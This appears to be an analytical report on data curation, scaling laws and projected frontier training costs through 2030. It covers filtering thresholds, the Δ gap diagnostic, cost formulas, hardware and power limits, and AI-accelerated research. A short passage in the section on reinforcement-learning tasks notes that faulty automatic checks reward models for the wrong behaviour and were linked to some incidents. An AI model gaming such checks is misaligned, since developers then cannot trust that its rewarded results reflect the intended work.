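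When pairs are ranked by a refined version of CLIP similarity, the fitted curves favour keeping the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% up to 350 million and the top 30% beyond that. DataComp sets the training budget equal to the size of the pool, so its winning filters are the best only when the two are equal. Larger pools may also postpone the reversal, because CLIP-style training compares each image with the captions of other images, and a larger pool offers many more image-caption combinations.

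The same thing happens with text in the following example. Suppose a pool contains 100 billion tokens. A strict filter keeps the best 10 billion, each worth three average tokens. A loose filter keeps 30 billion, each worth two on average. The quality values are invented, and repeated tokens are discounted using Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. The middle columns give the equivalent number of fresh, average tokens, in billions.

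| Tokens processed | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter | Strict filter's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | **30** | 20 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 100 billion | **233** | 190 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 400 billion | 447 | **564** | 372 | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 479 | **856** | 777 | 0.5 |
| 3 trillion | 480 | 959 | **1,383** | below 0.5 |

The multiplier, which compares the strict filter with no filter, starts at 3 and falls below 1 at about 520 billion tokens. It falls because the strict filter leaves too little text, even though the quality of that text doesn't change. For a 1-billion-parameter model at the prices used earlier, the best choice changes from the strict filter to the loose one between a $1,250 run and a $5,000 run. If repetition is as harmful as Chai and Xiong found, these changes come sooner.

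A developer with a larger pool could use the strict filter in longer runs. If the pool contained a trillion tokens and the filter kept 100 billion, the multiplier would fall below 1 only when the run reached about 5.2 trillion tokens. In this example, the multiplier depends on the size of the run relative to the pool, so a filter keeps its advantage as long as the supply of raw text grows as fast as the runs do.

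### Curating a finite pool

The supply of public text is not growing that fast. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* puts the stock of internet text at 200 to 500 trillion tokens, citing a 2024 study by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues. Predictions of when developers will run out have a poor record. In an earlier estimate, cited by Muennighoff and colleagues, Villalobos predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024 if models kept growing at the same pace.

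By a rough calculation, filtering the stock as strictly as DataComp-LM filters its pool would greatly reduce the size of the training run it could supply. DataComp-LM's filter keeps about 3.8 trillion of the pool's 240 trillion tokens. The same share of the whole stock would be 3 to 8 trillion tokens, and four passes over them would supply a run of 13 to 32 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 5 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP for four passes over the unfiltered stock. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although that total includes more than pretraining.

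The lower limit could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Many of the 3.8 trillion tokens are near-copies, and Su and colleagues counted only about 1 trillion unique ones, which would lower the limit about 14-fold. Developers who train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter also run out of text at a lower compute budget. Developers can raise the limit by adding code, private archives or synthetic data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing up to half of the text with code did not hurt performance on language tasks, so adding code can double the supply of training data.

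With enough training compute, a model would do best on unfiltered data. *Bitter Lesson* tested this by comparing unfiltered web text with the 13% of it that passes RefinedWeb's filters. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text became the better choice after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten passes over 10 billion. Larger models reached this point in fewer passes. Extrapolating to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, *Bitter Lesson* predicts that unfiltered text would become the better choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP.

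At the prices of the $250 model, a run of that size would cost about $2 trillion. The extrapolation is also very long. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested, and it probably contains a higher share of duplicates. The result suggests that the best filter for the largest runs is looser than one chosen in small experiments, but it gives developers no reason to stop filtering in runs they can now afford.

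### Acceleration and advancement

Even with unlimited text, a curated corpus might lose its advantage because the uncurated run catches up. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of benefit that a comparison at a single budget can't distinguish. The paper compares a curated run with an uncurated baseline, which uses every source equally or keeps every example.

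- Curation brings advancement if it lowers the error that the model would reach with unlimited training data.
- Curation brings acceleration if the model reaches a given error with fewer examples than the baseline needs.

A developer can get both at once. But a benefit that consists only of acceleration disappears if training continues for long enough.

Advancement depends on the train–target gap, the mismatch between what the model is trained on and what it is judged on. Suppose there is no gap, the model's size is fixed, and training finds the best parameters. With unlimited data, the baseline then reaches the lowest possible average loss on its training distribution. The target has the same distribution, so no other choice of data can achieve a lower loss on it. A gap makes advancement possible but does not guarantee it, because the pool may contain no data that would close the gap.

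Wang and colleagues illustrate this with perceptrons like Sorscher's. When two sources counted equally in the target and one was noisier, giving the noisier source a larger share helped at small budgets. With more data the benefit vanished, and the best mixture matched the target. In a second experiment, the training labels came from a teacher whose boundary differed from the target's. Dropping examples with conflicting labels then gave lower error than keeping everything, and their analysis shows that this advantage persists with unlimited data.

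Without that difference between the teachers, no pruned set beat the full pool at any plotted budget. The exponential curve counts only the examples that the developer keeps, not the whole pool. If the error on the full pool falls as 1 ÷ P and pruning can at best match it, halving the error still takes a pool at least twice as large. Pruning then saves training compute, but the developer still has to collect just as much data and score it.

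### A test to run before curating

Nobody can observe the train–target gap directly, so Wang and colleagues propose a diagnostic, Δ, that needs only one baseline run. If training data and target match, the baseline should do about as well on the target as on its own training data. Some text is harder to predict than other text for any model, so they subtract the same difference for a reference model that has not seen the training data. With one training source and one target, the formula is

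Δ = |(target loss − training loss) for the baseline − (target loss − training loss) for the reference|

For example, suppose the baseline has a loss of 2.4 on its training text and 2.9 on the target, while the reference has 2.6 and 2.75. The target loss is higher than the training loss by 0.5 for the baseline and 0.15 for the reference, so Δ is 0.35. When the target consists of several sources, Δ is the sum of the weighted differences for each source.

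In the experiments, Δ was treated as a sign of a gap if it was more than three standard deviations above the values found when there was no gap. A value near zero is weaker evidence that no gap exists, since two datasets can differ in ways that average losses do not show. Δ was measured halfway through training, and earlier measurements led to the same conclusions.

### Language models with and without a gap

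The first experiments used models with 160 million parameters and text from seven sources, including web pages, books, code and Wikipedia. The team compared an equal mix of the sources with the mixtures chosen by five published methods. The table gives perplexity on the target (lower is better). The last two columns show how much one of the methods, TANDEM, improved on the equal mix at two model sizes.

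| Setting | Δ | Equal shares | Five methods | Gain, 160 million parameters | Gain, 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target matches the training sources | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Target is a source left out of training | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 | 8.95 | 5.31 |
| Only 300 million tokens available | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 | 2.58 | 2.29 |

By the end of training, the small differences between the methods were mostly within the variation between repeated runs. One method, RegMix, led by 3.5 points partway through but lost that lead. A developer who stopped at that point would have reported a substantial improvement.

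In the second setting, the team left Common Crawl pages out of the training data and used them as the target. All five methods did much better than equal shares, because they could give more weight to C4, which also consists of web pages. The gains had not shrunk at the largest budget tested.

The third setting is harder to interpret. With only 300 million tokens, equal shares meant repeating the smallest sources many times, and the model began to memorise them. Its training loss fell below its loss on new text from the same sources, which raised Δ. The five methods helped by repeating those sources less. This gap comes from a shortage of text, and a larger supply would remove it, so the proof about unlimited data does not cover this case. Here too, the lasting gain comes from avoiding the harm done by repetition.

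The team then tested data selection, using a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Training on all the tokens gave an average score of 17.2% on eight tests, mostly of mathematics. When the target was more text of the same kind, six ways of keeping 60% of the tokens gave scores between 14.3% and 17.5%. When the target was a collection of maths problems with worked solutions, the two methods that used the target to choose data scored 27.1% and 31.3%. The other methods don't use a target, so their scores stayed the same.

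As the team gradually shifted the target from web pages to problems, Δ rose from 0.016 to 0.158 and the best method's gain rose from 0.3 to 14.1 points. But Δ is a poor guide to the size of the gain across different kinds of task. In the table above, the setting with only 300 million tokens has the highest Δ but a much smaller gain than the setting with a source left out of training. BLADE (the best selection method) and TANDEM both come from earlier work by members of the same team.

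Few developers want a model that is good at predicting average web pages, so most web filtering starts with data that doesn't match the model's intended use. A filter chosen using exam-style questions shifts the training data towards those questions. As training grows, the benefit of that shift could last longer than the benefit of reduced training time.

### Larger models may need less filtering

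A gap might matter less as models grow. A perceptron has only one boundary, so training it on two sources with different rules forces a compromise. A large language model can often tell from context whether it is reading a textbook or an advert, and learn to predict each without getting worse at the other. *Bitter Lesson* proves a version of this for a very simple network. Irrelevant tasks do no harm if the network has enough capacity for every task in the mixture and the tasks' inputs do not overlap. With less capacity, the tasks interfere.

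To test the idea on language models, the team added web pages with shuffled words to a small pool of real text. The shuffled pages made a model with 15 million parameters worse. A model with 330 million parameters and enough training did better with them, unless they outnumbered the real text by eight to one. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to appear together, and a large enough model can use that information.

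Text that contradicts the target, by contrast, misleads models of any size. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong answer. To see how common such text is, the team had a language model judge web pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the right answer, and among the rest, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. If this holds for other subjects, web filters remove far more useless text than false text, and their benefit should shrink as models grow.

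Wang and colleagues' results loosely fit this explanation. When the target was a source left out of training, TANDEM lowered perplexity by 18% for the smaller model and 13% for one about seven times as large, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### Putting quality into the scaling law

In the simplest formula for predicting these effects, from Subramanyam and colleagues, quality changes only the size of the data penalty, so the compute multiplier stays constant with scale. Goyal and colleagues instead let quality change the exponent and repetition weaken it, which is why their curves cross.

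The largest study so far, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026), finds that data quality affects every constant in the scaling law. The team trained more than 2,000 models, with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of the same web data, which they had filtered, deduplicated or rewritten in different ways. The ranking of the datasets changed with scale and with whether compute, model size or data was the scarce resource.

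The exponents and coefficients tended to move together, which limits the value of a better exponent. A curation method can have a worse exponent and still be the better choice for every feasible training run. In one comparison, removing exact duplicates lowered the coefficient of the data penalty, B, from 442 to 157, but also lowered the exponent, b, from 0.171 to 0.156. The penalty therefore falls faster as data grows with the original corpus, but it would drop below the deduplicated corpus's penalty only after more than 10²⁷ tokens, vastly more text than exists.

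Some of the study's numbers are hard to believe. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text, but the fitted curves imply that it cut the compute needed for a given loss 100-fold. In FineWeb's tests, heavier deduplication brought little benefit. The fit for deduplicated text also puts the loss floor E at 0.05, compared with about 1.8 in the corrected version of Hoffmann's law, so the formula predicts that loss will keep falling almost to zero. Training the largest model on the largest dataset in the study's range would take only about 10²² FLOP, but the comparison extends to budgets thousands of times larger.

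The evidence is stronger for the changes in ranking than for the size of the savings, because other teams have trained models on both sides of the crossing point and found similar reversals. Ardalani and colleagues recommend comparing datasets by their whole scaling curves and testing the chosen dataset at or near the intended scale. For a developer planning a record-sized run, that test can cost a substantial part of what better data is supposed to save.

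## What a projection of training costs has to assume

A developer needs to forecast the cost of future training runs to judge whether such a test is worth its price. The simplest forecast applies a few growth rates to today's highest cost, but plausible rates give costs for 2030 that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

### Two formulas

For the most expensive run each year, the formula is

cost next year = cost this year × g ÷ h

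where g is the yearly growth in training compute and h is the yearly growth in chip performance per dollar. A developer that only wants to match an existing model doesn't need more compute each year, so g drops out:

cost next year = cost this year ÷ (h × a)

Here a is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, including better data.

The projections below start from Grok 4, at $500 million and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, and cover five years in 2023 dollars. They set h to 1.49, Epoch AI's current estimate. The fast case multiplies compute by 5 each year, the growth rate Epoch AI finds for language models since 2020. The middle case multiplies it by 4, a rate cited in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human ability. The slow case multiplies it by 2.5, the yearly growth in the total computing power of newly sold AI chips, so the largest run would take a constant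 share of new chips.

| Case | Compute growth (g) | Cost growth | Compute in mid-2030 (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Cost of buying the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 3.36 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | $213 billion | $4.3 trillion |
| Middle | 4 | 2.68 | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | $70 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Slow | 2.5 | 1.68 | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | $6.6 billion | $130 billion |

The last column assumes that the hardware costs 20 times as much to buy as the run uses up, as with GPT-4.

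The first year of the projection has passed, and by July 2026 the record cost should have reached $1.7 billion in the fast case, $1.3 billion in the middle case and $840 million in the slow case. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the record from Epoch AI's database up to that month and still puts it in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. That fits only the slow case, though the database may lack expensive runs that developers have not disclosed. If the record did stand still for a year, the fast case for 2030 falls from $213 billion to $63 billion.

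The second formula gives the cost of matching Grok 4 in mid-2030. The three values of a come from matching GPT-2, the 2024 fit to many language models, and the later comparison across benchmarks.

| Algorithmic progress (a) | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | $6.5 million |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | $280,000 |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10²² | $8,800 |

In the first row, matching Grok 4 takes about as much compute as training Gemini 1.0 Ultra did, and in the second it takes less than training DeepSeek-V3 did. The third row is hard to believe, because matching Grok 4 would take little more than half the compute used to train DataComp-LM's 7-billion-parameter model.

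Both tables assume that chips will keep improving as fast as they have since 2023. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives a longer-term average improvement of 1.3 times a year. At that rate, every cost in both tables roughly doubles.

### One-time and recurring data gains

Better data lowers the cost of a fixed level of performance because it is part of a. It does not change the cost of the record run in the first formula, but the run produces a better model. A compute multiplier m can be converted into the number of years of compute growth that would have the same effect:

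years = ln m ÷ ln g

Patel and Han's multiplier of 12 for six years of better corpora equals 1.5 years of compute growth if compute grows fivefold a year, or 2.7 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

A developer that gets this gain once moves 1.5 years ahead of where it would have been, and its lead grows further only if the gain recurs. At the average rate in Patel and Han's experiment, 1.5 times a year, each year of better data adds about three months' worth of compute growth.

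Suppose a is 3, the product of a factor of 1.5 from data and 2 from everything else. Matching Grok 4 in 2030 would then cost $280,000, or $2.1 million if the data gains had stopped in mid-2025. If a is 1.6 and data still contributes a factor of 1.5, data would account for nearly all the progress. The cost would then be $6.5 million, or $49 million if the data gains had stopped.

A newcomer that has been training on raw web text can get most of the one-time gain by downloading a good corpus. The leading developers presumably got that gain years ago, so a forecast of their costs should include only improvements still to come. The past rate of 1.5 is weak evidence of how large those improvements will be, because much of it came from better filtering of one web archive, and a developer can remove each piece of junk only once.

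### Why savings have not lowered budgets

Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that algorithmic progress would increase spending on compute, even as a share of the economy. Many commentators had predicted, when DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips.

A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose a developer spends S on compute, a multiplier m makes each dollar more effective, and revenue rises with the result:

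revenue = k × (mS)^ε

where k is a constant and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly revenue responds to better models. The spending that maximises profit is then proportional to m^(ε/(1 − ε)), which always rises with m. If ε is 0.5, doubling efficiency doubles spending. If ε is 0.2, it raises spending by 19%.

The model leaves out at least two cases. A developer who needs only a fixed level of performance, from a classifier for example, keeps the saving. If rivals adopt the same method, competition may lower the revenue from a given model, which reduces k.

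Total budgets have not fallen. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 total. The price of a chip-hour also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that developers' need for chips has not fallen.

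This does not prove that efficiency caused the extra spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast would probably have bought more chips anyway. Cheaper training may have helped create that revenue, but nobody can observe what the company would have spent without it.

The evidence is weaker for single runs. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the argument that temporary limits explain this pause in growth, including the time it takes to build data centres. That limit has since loosened. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP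 in 90 days, using nine times the training compute of Grok 4. Such a run may be under way unannounced, but developers may also prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

Developers have many other uses for compute, including experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute. Regular figures from several companies would show whether savings on final training runs go into research or into larger runs later.

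### Chips, power and finance

In the fast case, the largest training run would soon need more chips than one developer could plausibly obtain. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows 5-fold, the run's share doubles every year and reaches 80% after five years. In the middle case, it reaches 26%.

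Leading companies can still outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled each year, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry.

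Keeping up fourfold growth would then require worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double each year, even with better chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, just doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's annual output, and considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. AI investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction.

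Construction time also slows growth. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A developer can rent chips worth $30 million almost immediately. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, and a $300 billion investment may need new chip factories, which take four to five years. On this basis, they moved the projected date of the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

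The estimate covers a company's whole stock of compute, so a developer could still enlarge its biggest run by giving it a larger share of that stock. Some projects also move faster than usual, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which was built in 122 days. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3 times a year). If training runs had to fit in one data centre and last no longer than they do now, their compute could grow no faster than that. Training across several sites would relax this limit.

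Power demand is large but harder to treat as a firm limit. In a paper with EPRI, an electric power research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would each draw 4–16 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centres had a combined capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *AI in 2030* found no obstacle that would clearly stop growth before 2030, and forecast that developers would spread large runs over several sites, partly to ease the demand for power.

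### When efficiency depends on growth

The two formulas treat g and a as independent. The two rates are probably linked, because researchers need compute to find better methods and because some methods help more in larger runs. If so, when compute grows more slowly, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance would also fall more slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the first link. They assume that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute:

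dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the accumulated compute multiplier and E is the compute used for experiments. The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures the benefit of more experiments. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute therefore halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

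If growth in research compute fell from 5 to 2.5 times a year, the value of *a* would fall from 3 to about 1.9. Matching Grok 4 in 2030 would then cost about $3 million, instead of the $280,000 in the cheap-replication table.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. They use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. The central assumption is debatable, because researchers' work also produces better algorithms. Allowing for human labour changes their result little, but they deliberately exclude the possibility that AI labour removes the need for more compute.

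The second link concerns gains that grow with scale, such as the advantage of transformers in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. A team at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If so, a developer with a fixed supply of chips might miss the next important advance.

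In a reply published on 26 November 2026, Davidson examined how much this matters for whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without more chips. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the better model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had instead tested the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, so the gain without growth in compute would be 2.5-fold.

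Davidson concludes that the effect is small if, as seems likely, companies compare their methods with recent ones. But the small yearly difference compounds. After five years, progress of 3.3 times a year gives a total more than four times as large as progress of 2.5 times a year, so the difference matters in a forecast to 2030 if compute growth stops.

If training runs grow more slowly, the benefit of a strict data filter may last longer, because it shrinks as runs outgrow the supply of good text. Better data could therefore make up a larger share of progress while compute is scarce, even if total progress is slower.

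### Tasks instead of text

More of the compute now goes into reinforcement learning, where the data consists mainly of tasks and environments. An environment is a setting where a model can act, such as a computer with faulty software, plus an automatic check of the result. Anthropic has thousands of environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Kaplan's post.

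Training on a small set of tasks can use a great deal of compute because the model generates its own training text as it attempts them. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable problems to generate trillions of tokens for training. The supply of human-written text therefore limits training less, but developers need enough suitable tasks.

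Curation here means choosing tasks of the right difficulty and fixing faulty checks. With some training methods, a model learns only from differences between its attempts at the same task. If it makes 16 attempts at a task that it solves half the time, the attempts almost always include both successes and failures. If it solves the task only 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of cases, and the model learns nothing from them. A developer that removes such tasks saves most of the compute it would have used on them, though it may want to bring them back once the model improves.

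A faulty check can do more harm than a spam page, because it rewards the model for the wrong behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan warns that a limit based only on pretraining loss would push developers further towards reinforcement learning. Such a limit could therefore raise spending on tasks and environments without lowering total training spending.

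Recent progress may include a one-time gain from the shift to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers made this shift. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute can rise from about 1% to a large fraction only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Anyone who estimates *a* from this period and extends it to 2030 assumes that something else will replace that gain.

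### AI systems that run the experiments

AI systems that do research could replace it. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

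These estimates cover AI research in general, and METR did not publish a separate one for data. Curation seems well suited to automation, because an agent can write a filter, train a small model on the filtered data and measure the model's score. Many such experiments cost less than $100 each. The agent can repeat them thousands of times, which helps in a field that relies more on testing than on theory.

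Tom's Hardware describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model has to make training code run faster. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Engineers have already optimised the code for their largest runs, so a 52-fold gain on test code does not mean an equal cut in the cost of a training run.

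Faster work also speeds up only part of the research. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier 2026 assessment, estimated that making engineering 1.6 times as fast made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Experiments still need chips, and an agent that tests a thousand filters on small models may find one that fails on a large model. METR's later estimate is much higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

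In the second formula, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress squares a, from 3 to 9, because each year then brings two years of savings at the old pace. If the doubled pace held until 2030, matching Grok 4 would cost less than in any row of the earlier table. One year of acceleration at one company is too little evidence to project that far, but it is a good reason not to treat 6 as an upper limit.

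### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts extend past growth, and they differ mainly in which limits they add.

| Forecast | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in Fortune (2024) | April 2024 | Extends the trend in hardware cost | $140 billion of hardware for the costliest model by 2030 |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | September 2025 | Extends several trends and checks for obstacles | 10²⁹ FLOP and a cluster costing about $200 billion by 2030 |
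| Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho | 2025 | Adds construction delays to the trend | Trillion-dollar cluster in about 2035 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | Uses OpenAI's spending projections | Compute growth slows from about 2028 |
| Epoch AI, *Frontier labs* | May 2026 | Compares leading companies' growth with the chip supply | Leading companies' growth slows within a few years unless AI transforms the economy |
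| *From AGI to ASI* | June 2026 | Multiplies growth in compute and efficiency | Effective compute grows about 10 times a year |

The April 2024 forecast was a median with a very wide range. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Its median is still close to the $130 billion of hardware in the slow case above.

*AI in 2030* projects that training costs will grow by a factor of 2–3 a year and that developing a single model will cost billions of dollars. Its projected 10²⁹ FLOP is 200 times Grok 4's compute. Reaching that by mid-2030 requires compute to grow by a factor of only 2.9 a year, below the historical rate of 4–5 that the report gives. At the chip prices assumed here, such a run would cost about $14 billion. If compute instead grew from Grok 4's level by a factor of 4 or 5 a year, the run would be much larger and less plausible.

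Effective compute, the measure in the last row, is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* cites yearly growth of 4 times for physical compute and 6 times for algorithms, which multiply to 24, but it uses 10 as a conservative rate. A rate of 10 could come from physical compute growing 2.5 times a year and algorithms improving 4 times, or from physical compute growing 5 times and algorithms improving 2 times. Both cases give the same capability forecast, but the record run in mid-2030 costs $6.6 billion in the first and $213 billion in the second.

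Other forecasts estimate the number of large models rather than the cost of the largest one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs $100 million, and five years of chip improvement at the recent rate would lower that to about $14 million. Many more companies could then afford such a run, even if the cost of the most expensive run kept rising.
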